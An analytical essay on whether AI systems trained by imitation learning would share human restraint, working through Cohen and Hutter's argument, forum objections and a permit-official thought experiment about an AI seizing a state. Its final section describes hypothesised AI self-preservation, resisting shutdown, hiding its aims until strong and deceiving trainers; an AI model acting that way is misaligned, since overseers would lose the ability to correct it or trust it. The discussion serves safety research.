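# Whether powerful imitators of human thought would generalise as humans do

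## Two questions about machines that imitate people

Imitation learning methods train an AI system on records of what people did, so that it learns to do the same. An imitator is a system trained to predict or reproduce what humans say or do, rather than to achieve a result. Engineers have used imitation learning to teach cars to steer, and the language models behind today's chatbots start out as imitators of human writing. Some AI safety researchers think even very capable imitators would be comparatively safe, since most people do not try to seize power or wipe each other out. Others doubt that people would behave well with the power such a system could have, or that the system would keep behaving like a person once it had that power.

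In a hypothetical case, an official has spent twenty years deciding building permit applications. She checks the documents, refers doubtful files to a colleague and sends back gifts. Engineers train an AI on the record of her decisions, and it does the job so well that the government gradually puts it in charge of the treasury, the police and the electoral roll as well. Eventually the AI could take control of the whole state, an option the official never had, and nobody could stop it.

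The template question is whether human reasoning would be safe in a very powerful system, even if the system copied it exactly. In this example, it is the question of what the official would have done with that option. The copying question is whether a system that matches human outputs in training would also choose as humans do in new situations. Here, that means whether the AI would do what she would have done.

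A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the other, though the two are easy to confuse because the same twenty years of honest permits seem to bear on both. The argument in Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) requires a yes to both. They answer the question about the template by arguing that very few humans would accept human extinction even if they controlled humanity, and the question about the copying by arguing that an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

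### How a system learns to imitate

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, explains it using the example of a car. While a person drives, cameras and other sensors record the road, and the car logs how she steers and changes gear. Each record pairs a situation with the action she took in it. A model then learns to predict the action from the situation.

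The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a situation, it outputs a probability for each action the human might take. During training, the computer goes through recorded situations one at a time, changing the parameters a little each time to make the human's actual action more probable.

The usual measure of error is the log-loss:

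$$-\log p(\text{human action} \mid \text{situation})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the human took. Suppose an official receives a permit application without a land survey and can either approve it or refer it to a colleague. She refers it. If the model gave referral a probability of 0.6, its loss on this record is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. If the model gave referral a probability of only 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

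People are not consistent, though. Say the official refers 80 out of 100 such files and approves the other 20, for reasons that the records do not capture. A model that gives referral a probability of 0.8 has the lowest average loss, about 0.50. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of about 0.93, because its loss on each of the 20 approvals is 4.61. Minimising the log-loss therefore moves the model towards the official's actual habits, including lapses. No term in the formula measures whether referral was wise or what became of the building, and the average covers only situations that somebody recorded.

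### From human text to an assistant

Training a model to predict text fits the same scheme, with writing as the behaviour being cloned. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far is the situation and the next token is the action, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out. When the official has typed "The survey is missing, so I have", the model's loss on the next token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one she actually types. The loss for a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

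OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 both report more than ten trillion tokens of training text. Text on that scale comes from an enormous number of people, including careful officials and swindlers. Some of it is synthetic text, generated by software, which Anthropic lists alongside prose and code. So "the human" whom a language model imitates is much less definite than the official in the permit office.

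A language model trained only to predict text, called a base model, makes a poor assistant. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with five more, because quizzes usually list one question after another. Post-training is the further training, by examples and by reward, that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for example by testing code the model wrote.

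Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation. The model trains on example answers, and the loss is the log-loss again, as *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes. Imitation stops being the only aim when reward comes in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then trains to maximise an objective that *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives in full and that comes down to

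$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}$$

The second part is the KL penalty, which grows as the action probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

In the permit example, suppose the reference model refers with probability 0.8 and approves with probability 0.2, as the official does, and the reward is 1 for approving and 0 for referring. When β is 1, the policy that maximises the objective approves about 40 per cent of the time. When β is 0.25, it approves about 93 per cent of the time. The official's habits are still the starting point, but the reward outweighs them if the penalty is light enough.

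Today's leading systems are not pure imitators, then. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. That is a sweeping claim, since companies publish little about how they train their models, but the use of reinforcement learning is easy to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and Microsoft AI (2026) reports many thousands of steps of it for MAI-Thinking-1. An argument that pure imitators are safe therefore covers such systems only in part. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and whose training makes them "as competent as possible, not as human-like as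 possible", and they think the danger lies with those agents.

### What happens outside the records

Generalisation is how a learner behaves on inputs that differ from those it trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Offering a whole state to a system that learned from permit files is about as large a shift as one could devise, but small shifts matter too, and an imitator can cause them through its own errors. A system trained to imitate a human driver steers slightly wrong, which puts the car a little closer to the verge than the human ever drove. The training records contain nothing about how to recover from there, so the next error is likely to be bigger. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the same problem in text, where each token a model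 produces becomes part of the situation for the next one.

Their paper is useful for seeing what theory can guarantee. Start with the favourable case, in which some setting of the model would reproduce the human's behaviour exactly. An earlier result that they restate says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *D* is a distance between the imitator's sequences of actions and the human's, |Π| is the number of candidate models and *n* is the number of recorded sequences. More records bring the imitator as close to the human as one likes, and the length of the sequences does not appear in the bound. In the less favourable case no candidate matches the human exactly. Training on log-loss can then pick a model whose squared distance from the human grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, even though a better candidate was available.

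The favourable result does not show that the answer to the copying question is yes, because it assumes that the situations in which the imitator works come from the same source as the records. Another million permit files will make the AI resemble the official more closely when it handles permits, but the theorem does not cover what the AI does when it could take over the state.

Inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well, partly determines what the imitator does in cases its training data doesn't cover. Suppose the official turned down every application from her relatives, and all of those applications happened to be incomplete. "Refuse incomplete applications" and "refuse relatives" fit those files equally well. The rules give different answers when a cousin sends in a complete application, and nothing in the files shows which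 rule the learner should follow.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a higher-stakes version of this, drawn from the AI researcher David Krueger. In some contexts, every action people took may also have been the best one for reaching their goal. The records from those contexts would fit "does what a person would do" and "does whatever works best" equally well, and a learner biased towards simplicity might settle on the second. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data at once, and that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few would be oddly cumbersome. Their reply is also a claim about inductive bias, because the disagreement is over which explanation is simpler for a real learner, and the log-loss alone doesn't determine that.

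### Exact copies and output matches

An exact copy is a system that would respond as the human would in every situation, including ones nobody has observed. The idealised example is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of one person's brain accurate enough to react to anything just as she would. Nobody has made one of a human, but it is useful as a thought experiment because it answers the copying question by definition. If an emulation of the official would seize the state, then so would she, and the only remaining question is about the template.

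Training can show only an output match, meaning that the model agrees with human behaviour in the situations covered by training and testing. A model can achieve a very good output match without copying what caused the human's behaviour. CeSIA gives an example from conversation, where people leave many questions unasked because they already know the answers. A model that imitates their conversation will skip the same questions at the same rate, but it lacks the knowledge, so it makes things up.

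In procedure cloning, which CeSIA also describes, the model learns to reproduce the expert's intermediate steps, including the dead ends in a search, as well as the final action. It performs better in test environments that differ from the training ones. This narrows the gap but does not close it, because the steps also come only from cases that someone recorded, and few of the steps in a person's moral reasoning are available to record.

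A high test score also shows less than one might hope. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that language models do better on a test the more closely its word frequencies resemble those of their training text, and concludes that many standard tests are only weakly different from that text. Although the finding is about ordinary benchmarks and not tests of conduct, it is a reason to check, for any impressive match, how much the test differed from the training text.

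### Four combinations

The answers to both questions are matters of degree. One official may deserve more trust than another, and an AI imitating an official might act as she would in mildly unusual cases but not in very strange ones. Still, it helps to treat each answer as yes or no and consider what each combination would mean for safety.

If human reasoning is a safe template and the AI chooses as humans would, imitation is enough. The AI leaves the state alone because the official would have. Developers then need to choose good people to copy, copy them well, and avoid spoiling the result with other kinds of training.

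Suppose instead that the template is safe but the copying fails. The official would have declined to take over, but the AI does so, even though it agreed with her on every permit. Tests on familiar cases would have given no warning, so safety would depend on finding out how the system generalises, either by looking inside it or by testing it in situations much further from its training.

If the template is unsafe and the copying succeeds, better imitation makes the system no safer. Perhaps the official was honest for twenty years mainly because she had supervisors, courts above her and very little to gain. If so, a system that reasoned as she does but lacked those limits would seize control of the state, just as she would have. The remedies are the ones societies already use on people: dividing power, imposing outside checks, and not giving anyone that much control.

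In the remaining case, the human template is unsafe and the AI also fails to copy it. The AI might turn down control of the state where the official would have seized it, or it might do something worse than any human would think of. Knowledge of human nature would be a poor guide to which of these would happen, and a safe outcome would need some explanation other than the system's resemblance to people.

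## The case that a good imitation would share human restraint

The opening argument of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* takes up a single paragraph. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, in the sense of making everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few humans would accept human extinction, even if they had total control.
3. So an imitator that gained total control and then caused or allowed human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one.
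4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not gain total control and then cause or allow human extinction.

These steps follow the preprint. In its abstract, Cohen and Hutter mention "a simple argument to that effect" before their replies to critics. Their shorter abstract for the November 2025 *AI Magazine* version covers only their examination of six arguments that imitators are dangerous. It leaves out the simple argument, but that is no sign that they have dropped it.

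In the preprint, Cohen and Hutter also use the argument to place the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that training an imitator will end in disaster. Since the target of training is safe, they think that person should have to make every step of the story plausible. Their replies to the six arguments, most of which describe some part of the imitator hijacking its behaviour, defend step 4. They treat steps 1 and 2, which are claims about people, as close to obvious.

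### Seizing control and causing extinction

Step 5 rules out only a combination of two events. If the AI in the permit office took over the state and ruled it for centuries with everybody alive, the conclusion would still be true.

The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that the imitator takes control, multiplied by the chance that it then causes or allows extinction. Suppose half of all people would take total control if they could, and one in a thousand of those would then cause or allow extinction. A faithful copy of a randomly chosen person, given the option, would take control with probability 1/2 and cause or allow extinction with probability 1/2,000. Step 2 can therefore support the conclusion about extinction almost on its own, even if many people would take control. The claim that an imitator would not take control has to rest on step 1.

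How much this matters depends on what one wants to prevent. Cohen and Hutter write about threats to humanity's continued existence, and step 2 is the important step for that purpose. But many people who worry about existential risk also count a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and step 2 does not rule that out. Step 2 is also a claim about what people would accept, so it does not cover mistakes, such as a war that ends humanity even though the ruler who started it had no wish to do so.

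### Barnett's objection

In April 2024 Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often debate AI risk. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied the same day that he agreed with the paper's title and basic thesis but thought its argument was weak.

Barnett objects to how Cohen and Hutter use step 1. He says that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, and it doesn't follow that nobody would have wanted to. We have no data on what a person would do if they suddenly acquired that power, and he finds it easy to imagine that some people would use it to subjugate everyone else.

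Before 1969 no human had walked on the Moon, because no one had been able to get there. Plenty of people wanted to go, so it would have been badly wrong to conclude that a good imitation of a human would turn down a seat on the rocket.

Cohen and Hutter themselves argue that an imitator's story about an AI taking over the world would not contain a working plan, because human authors cannot produce one. Barnett thinks the opening argument would have been stronger if it had relied on such limits on ability, although he doubts that weakness can keep AI systems safe in the long run. But it would then have been an argument about what imitators can do, so it would not have shown whether they share human restraint.

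### What an empty record can show

Barnett's objection can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the share of people who would take total control if they could, and *q* the share who ever could. Assume for now that the wish and the opportunity are unrelated, so that a randomly chosen person takes control with probability *pq*. The probability that nobody does so in *N* independent lives is

$$(1-pq)^N$$

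Statisticians call this the likelihood of *p*, which is the probability of the record we have if *p* takes a given value. A record favours one value over another only to the extent that their likelihoods differ. When *q* is 0, the expression equals 1 for every *p*, so a history without a takeover is certain whether nine people in ten would seize control or one in a million would. This is true however large *N* is, so the many billions of people who never ruled the world are no evidence about *p*.

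If *q* is tiny but above zero, the number of people who had the option, about *qN*, is what matters. The table gives the likelihood of three values of *p* for different numbers of people who had the option, all of whom declined.

| Share who would take control (*p*) | Nobody had the option | 1 person declined | 100 people declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | about 0.00003 |
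| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | about 0.37 |

A hundred refusals would favour a *p* of 0.01 over a *p* of 0.1 by roughly 14,000 to 1. But they would not show that *p* is negligible, because a *p* of 0.03 would still have a likelihood of about 0.05, and three people in a hundred is a lot if the prize is the whole world. We are actually in the column where nobody had the option.

The assumption that the wish for total control is unrelated to the opportunity to take it is also generous. People who come close to great power have often spent years seeking it, so the share who would take total control is probably higher among those who might get the chance than among people in general.

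None of this makes *p* large. Someone might have good reasons, from psychology or from history on a smaller scale, to think that most people would decline, but the fact in step 1 alone cannot show that they would.

### Grilo's replies

Grilo accepted that in a sense we have "zero data", but offered several reasons to expect restraint. The reasons support different parts of the argument.

Grilo's first reason is that extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer. He says that a random person given 10 million dollars would have little desire to take risks to reach 10 trillion, which he puts at 10 per cent of global resources. They could do well for themselves and their families by putting the money in an index fund. A good imitator would share this disposition and stop acquiring power long before it had a chance at total control. Grilo is defending step 1, read as a claim about what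 people want: nobody has taken control partly because few people seek the means to do so.

How much diminishing returns deter someone from a gamble depends on the odds. Suppose a person with 10 million dollars is offered a bet that would leave them with 10 trillion if it succeeds and 10,000 if it fails. Someone who values every dollar equally would take the bet if the chance of success were above about one in a million. Someone who values each tenfold increase in wealth equally would gain six such increases from success and lose three from failure, so they would take it only if the chance were above one in three. This second person would refuse a bet that is very unlikely to succeed, as human bids for world power have always been, but would accept one with a nine in ten chance. Grilo's point therefore helps to explain why few people try to take control. It is a much weaker reason to think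 that *p* is low, because *p* is the share who would take control if they were sure of getting it.

Barnett agreed that a good imitator would probably share these diminishing returns and so avoid very large risks, but he still thought the main reason for the empty record was the lack of any feasible strategy. He pointed out that plenty of people want wealth and power. Grilo answered that very few would want 10 trillion dollars without the broad consent of others. Barnett disagreed. He said that if people could keep and spend the money without penalty, he would be very surprised if fewer than 1 per cent wanted it, and surprised even if fewer than 10 per cent did. Neither of them cited a survey, and a tenth of the world's resources is not total control, so these are two people's guesses about a quantity similar to *p*. Still, at Barnett's lower figure, a hundred randomly chosen people would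 include, on average, one who wanted the money.

Grilo also argued that humans usually acquire power gradually, so a good imitator would treat a sudden leap in its own power as very unlike human behaviour. This defends steps 1 and 3, because it would make a rapid takeover out of character as well as unprecedented. Barnett again answered that the slow pace comes from the limits of people's abilities, and he thought some people would increase their own power explosively if they knew how. An imitator could also gain power gradually and still end up in control. In the permit office example, the government hands over power one department at a time, so wariness of sudden gains would give an AI no reason to object.

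Grilo expects competition among many imitators, none of which becomes nearly omnipotent overnight, and he notes that past inventions have tended to spread across the economy. Such competition would make step 5 more likely to be true without making any of the claims about people more likely. In the notation above, it keeps *q* low for each imitator and doesn't change *p*. Barnett accepted the point and argued that it supported his own side, since competition would make imitators safe by limiting their power, whatever their motives.

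Grilo's last reason was that people like power in large part because they like to be praised, and after human extinction nobody would be left to praise them. He added that anyone who endorsed extinction would be endorsing their own death and that of their family and friends. These are good reasons for step 2 as far as humans go, but they don't count against seizing control, because someone who craves admiration has a motive to rule people as well as to keep them alive.

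Human extinction would kill the official but not a program that imitates her, so these reasons may not all apply to an AI. If the program acts as though it were a woman with a body and a sister, her reasons still apply. If it instead works out what she would do as software that can outlive everyone, one of Grilo's reasons disappears and the others may weaken. Cohen and Hutter's argument works best in the first case, where the imitator does what the human would do in her own situation.

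By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Grilo conceded that there would be a significant risk of tyranny and oppression if a random human suddenly gained control over all humanity, though he thought such a sudden gain very unlikely. Barnett said that he too was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want to cause extinction. He added that this was a guess about a situation nobody has experienced, and that people should not present it as a lesson of thousands of years of history. Step 2 is therefore a plausible judgement about human psychology. Step 1 is true, but it is weak evidence that people, or good imitations of them, would decline to take control.

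### Which people the imitator copies

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller joined the thread a day later to dispute step 2. He wrote that some people, including some radical environmentalists and religious extremists, do want human extinction, or at least the deaths of a large part of humanity. He also named antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence. He wrote that they are usually careful not to call for extinction as a solution to suffering, but that such calls seem to follow from their view. Imitating such people faithfully would make an AI dangerous.

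Grilo replied that such groups will not train the most powerful models because of the cost, which he put at 630 million dollars for Google's Gemini. The leading models imitate people in general, who are against extinction. He also distinguished between calling for extinction and being willing to bring it about alone. He thought most people who argue for a smaller population would not kill anyone, even if they faced no consequences.

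That seems right about most of Miller's examples, but it changes step 2. "Very few humans would accept extinction" becomes a statement about the particular people a developer chooses to copy, plus a prediction that developers who choose worse people will stay behind. A small share of dangerous people is reassuring if the developer copies one carefully chosen person, but less reassuring if the training data includes everyone and the model can imitate any of them on request.

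### What a copy inherits

Suppose that a developer could make an exact copy of a person. The human record reflects *pq*, where *p* is the chance that a person wants total control and *q* is the chance that someone who wants it gets the opportunity. The copy inherits only *p*. Its opportunities depend on its own circumstances, such as how fast it runs, what tools it can use and what people have put it in charge of. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that even a system trained purely by imitation could come to exceed human abilities, for instance by replicating itself. If a copy of a random person has the option of total control, the chance that it takes over is *p*, however low *q* is for humans.

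A formal result supports the same conclusion. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) seek an imitator under which events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator, the person it learns from, had been acting the whole time. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting, its probability with their imitator acting also has an upper limit. This supports step 4 much more firmly than the remark that an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. But the theorem compares the imitator with the demonstrator at the same controls. If those controls include a way to take over the world, the theorem is useful only if the demonstrator would be unlikely to use it, so we still need to estimate *p*.

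Developers would probably run many copies at once, which changes the calculation again. Suppose *p* is 0.01. If a thousand different people each got the option independently, the chance that all of them would decline is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so somebody would almost certainly accept. A thousand copies of one randomly chosen person would share her character and so all make the same choice, which means the chance that all of them would decline is about 0.99. The expected number who accept is ten in both cases, but with the copies it comes from a 1 per cent chance that all thousand accept. Real copies would differ somewhat, since each would have its own experiences and luck, but their choices would still be far more correlated than those of strangers.

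The same dependence limits what one can learn from watching copies. A hundred strangers declining total control would be strong evidence about people, but a hundred copies of the official declining it in the same circumstances would amount to roughly one observation. The likelihood of that observation would be 0.9 if *p* were 0.1 and 0.99 if *p* were 0.01, so it would barely help to distinguish between the two values. The copies' refusals would be good evidence about the official herself, provided that the copies believed the option was real. For a developer who intended to deploy only her, that might be more useful than an estimate of *p*.

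Dependence also affects Grilo's argument from competition. Imitators of different people can hold each other in check because their goals differ. Copies of one person might cooperate, since they would share the same goals and have good reason to trust one another. But they might become rivals if that person wanted to be in charge personally.

A model that imitates a whole population falls somewhere between these cases. Training on log-loss pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies in human behaviour. If it somehow learned the right frequency for this choice, it would take control with probability *p* each time it acted as a fresh member of the population. Even if only 1 per cent of people would take control, so that *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one attempt in a hundred independent opportunities is about 63 per cent.

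### Whether restraint would keep pace with ability

All of this assumes that the copying succeeds. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth argues that an imitator's restraint might last as long as its competence does, which would make failures of copying less dangerous than they seem.

According to Wyeth, an AI can act on a particular person's values only if it represents her in enough detail to capture what she cares about, and that representation reliably steers its actions. He thinks the second part is surprisingly hard to get exactly right. An AI could understand her values perfectly without being guided by them. He thinks imitation avoids this problem because the AI acts by running its model of her. Her values already steer the model's choices as they steer hers, so engineers don't need to connect them to a separate decision-maker.

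Many safety researchers fear that an AI's capabilities will generalise farther than its alignment, meaning that it will stay competent in new situations where it no longer behaves well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out both sides of the dispute in *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review*. Optimists say that a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient can guide an AI in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has that motivation in the first place.

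Suppose engineers had rewarded the permit AI for clearing files quickly, and it had learned to plan. Its planning would work as well in the treasury as in the permit office, but a goal such as "clear the queue" could do great harm in the treasury. Wyeth claims that a carefully built imitator would not stay competent while pursuing harmful goals in this way, because its ability to pursue goals comes from imitating a person whose goals are acceptable. Far from its training data, it might model the official poorly, but it would then be bad at acting like a competent official as well as an honest one. People could notice its confused behaviour and correct it, so developers could learn from their mistakes.

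This argument is attractive, and it fills a gap in Cohen and Hutter's step 4, which covers how well the imitator imitates but not how it behaves when it imitates badly. Its weakness is that it assumes competence and restraint would decline together. Human records contain an enormous amount about how to run a treasury, including the results of good and bad decisions, but nothing about the choice between taking and refusing total control, for the reason Barnett gave. A model could therefore extrapolate the official's skill quite accurately but have little basis for predicting her restraint.

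Wyeth himself requires that the model keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods, which he regards as a hard problem of engineering and theory. His longer proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, credits Cohen with advocating the same general direction. He considers the biggest obstacle to be ensuring that the learner has to predict only the person and never the rest of the world, which means giving it every outside fact that influences what she does. If the official's decisions depend on phone calls that nobody recorded, a model trained on those decisions must learn to predict the callers as well, and some of its ability will come from something other than imitating her. Wyeth says avoiding this would take a very carefully constructed learning environment, and he isn't sure how difficult it would be in practice.

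Training on internet text is very different from that environment. To predict the next word of a news report, a language model has to predict both the events and how the reporter would describe them. Even if Wyeth's argument holds for a careful copy of one person, it does not directly apply to the imitators that companies have built so far.

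## The case that human reasoning is an unsafe template even if copied exactly

Suppose the AI in the permit office is an exact copy of the official, so the only question left is whether her reasoning is a safe template. Several writers think the copy would still be dangerous, mostly for reasons that don't depend on her being a bad person.

### Judgement formed in familiar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, made one version of the case in December 2018 in two short posts on the forum LessWrong, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems have trouble with distribution shifts, where conditions differ from those they were trained in, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this problem. People's moral instincts formed in a narrow range of conditions and may produce close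 to random answers outside it.

At first Dai thought people probably had something like software bugs, which made them behave badly in rare cases. He later came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. If he is right, almost any large change in someone's circumstances could take them out of that region.

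Dai imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer and finding that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He asks whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether the answer depends on saving it first, intending to resume it, or the existence of identical creatures in many other copies of the game. Few people have firm intuitions about this, and always leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. An exact copy of the official would be as unprepared for such questions as she is, but it would face them about itself from its first day, because it is a program that people can pause, save and duplicate.

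Dai worried mainly about people with helpful AIs. Such AIs could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them pleasures they could not resist, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Even an honest attempt to find out what someone most wants could go wrong. A search through millions of options may turn up one that she ranks first because her judgement fails there, much as an image classifier fails on an adversarial example, a picture altered to fool it. A powerful copy of the official could run such a search on its own preferences, with the same risk.

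Other people might also exploit these weaknesses on purpose, and Dai thinks attack is easier than defence. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to test for that. Cutting the target off from all outside contact would protect her but also stop her from learning from anyone. Copies are even more exposed than people, because someone who got hold of one could try a million arguments on it, restarting it after each failure, and then use the successful argument on all the other copies.

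One researcher replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments far from the one humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data. Dai accepted that careful reasoning might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly company. But he thought this might be true only of the few people who are especially good at such reasoning, and that it could often go wrong in the short run.

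Another commenter trusted reflection less than instinct, because a grand theory of society can lead someone to conclude that he should kill a whole class of people, even though his gut feeling is that this is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from the narrowest data of all, though he later suggested that instinct and reasoning act as checks on each other. The check fails when both err in the same direction, and Dai suggested Nazism and cults as cases where some people had exploited this failure in others.

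It is also hard to see how a person's values could be wrong if they are the standard for a good choice. One answer is that people often reject their past choices. A man who gambles away his savings will usually agree later that he judged badly, so we can call his choice a failure without appealing to objective morality. This answer helps less when someone's values change so thoroughly that the person never regrets it.

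Dai's case rests on an analogy between human minds and trained networks, and he has said he would like to see empirical evidence of how big the problem is. The analogy is a good reason to look for such failures but a poor guide to how often they would happen. His proposed remedy also assumes that people reason well enough in the right conditions. He thinks idealised humans could be safer than real ones, for example emulations living with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, and that an AI could take its final goals from what they would conclude. Software that imitates a person while running the treasury, the police and the electoral roll would be operating in very different conditions.

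Our evolutionary history is a reason to distrust human values even in familiar conditions. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that discredits them. For instance, if people favour their own group only because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, this tendency is poor evidence that favouring one's group is right. Dale and Saad also think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

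### Small differences in values

Even if the official stayed level-headed through all of this, she might still build a future that other people would hate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this possibility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He begins with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that human value is fragile. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single perfect experience, repeated for ever, which Yudkowsky would regard as nearly worthless.

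The usual argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options people normally meet, but a very powerful agent searches a much larger space, including very strange options, where the agreement may break down. If it does, scoring highest on one set of values is no evidence that an option scores well on the other.

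Suppose a woman and a man each score a million possible futures, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The future she likes best will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her scoring and, in expectation, still about 4.4 above average by his. Now suppose their scores agree only about familiar futures and are unrelated for strange ones, and her favourite is a strange one. His expected score for it is then the same as for a strange future picked at random. A small difference in values therefore leads to disaster only if agreement also collapses at the extremes, and Carlsmith notes that advocates of the argument need to say a lot more about when and why it would.

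Carlsmith extends the argument to people. Some of his friends think endless repetition of the best experience would be fine, and some would be content with a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. Yudkowsky counts both views among the mistakes that would ruin the future. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that one should give to charity and not rob the poor, but their lines end in very different places. Classical and negative utilitarians also have a great deal in common, but classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and would see an empty universe as a disaster, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and would see it as a complete success.

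Optimists reply that people would come to agree if they all reflected carefully, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky himself has explained why reflection might not bring an AI's values into line with ours, and Carlsmith thinks the explanation applies to humans too. Evidence from the world can correct false beliefs, but it does not correct values in the same way. For example, two officials can check how many sites an inspector can visit in a day, but no such check would settle a disagreement about whether a happy life in a simulation is as good as a real one.

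Many human wants are also partial. People want good things for themselves, their families and their communities, and reflection does not obviously turn "good for Bob" into "good for Sally". An exact copy of the official would want status and comfort for itself, just as she wants them for herself. It may therefore compete even with her for these things instead of serving her.

Carlsmith follows the reasoning to a deliberately absurd end, in which each person can trust only their present self to run the future, because even reading another book or having indigestion might change their values. He does not conclude that everyone else is as dangerous as a hostile AI. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips, and that the premises are open to question in many ways. But to be consistent, anyone who holds that slightly wrong values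 make an AI fatal needs some further reason to be comfortable with an exact copy of a stranger.

In the LessWrong thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter argued that if people with different values were a threat simply by existing, ordinary population growth would be bad for everybody already alive. He didn't think it was, and doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better for him than one of 8 billion. Another replied that this confused two situations: what Alice does in ordinary life rarely leaves Bob worse off, but Bob might be appalled if she ruled the universe and filled the galaxies with whatever she liked best.

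They also disagreed about how much people care for one another. The defender of population growth thought the world runs mostly on selfishness, and quoted Adam Smith's remark that the baker sells us bread out of self-interest. His opponent thought the economy would collapse if everyone were willing to cheat whenever it was safe, and estimated that only about 1 per cent of people are. If most people care about others for their own sake, that is evidence about whether human reasoning is a safe template, but it comes from a world in which nobody has the power to decide the fate of galaxies.

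Shared human needs somewhat limit the damage. One of the commenters observed that almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Most people's ideal futures contain living people, so Carlsmith's argument gives more reason to fear a narrow or wasteful future under a human copy than to fear extinction, and it does little to weaken Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction.

### The wish to stay alive and in charge

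*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, argues that even ordinary human instincts and moral flaws could be a serious danger in a system with superhuman abilities. Humans are agents with goals, and they are not always trustworthy. An AI that learns from human text should therefore be expected to absorb the full range of human aims along with the language, in particular self-preservation and the pursuit of power.

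A system that wants to survive has to prevent people from switching it off. To be surer of this, it would end its dependence on people and then their ability to interfere, and in the extreme case it would get rid of them. Until it was strong enough, it would have good reason to hide what it wanted. Bengio and his co-authors describe this sequence for self-preserving AIs in general, and a copied human would want to survive from the start. Unlike the official herself, her copy would have a manager who could end its existence when a project closed, and many decent people believe they may lie or fight to avoid being killed. Carlsmith similarly observes, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that people generally resist both death and brainwashing.

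An AI that copied human reasoning might inherit deception in the same undramatic way. People misrepresent their opinions to get what they want, but also to avoid trouble, as when an employee keeps a controversial view to himself. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that an AI might respond similarly if its trainers pressured it to say only acceptable things. A copy that hid its views in this way could be hard to supervise even if it had no plan to do harm.

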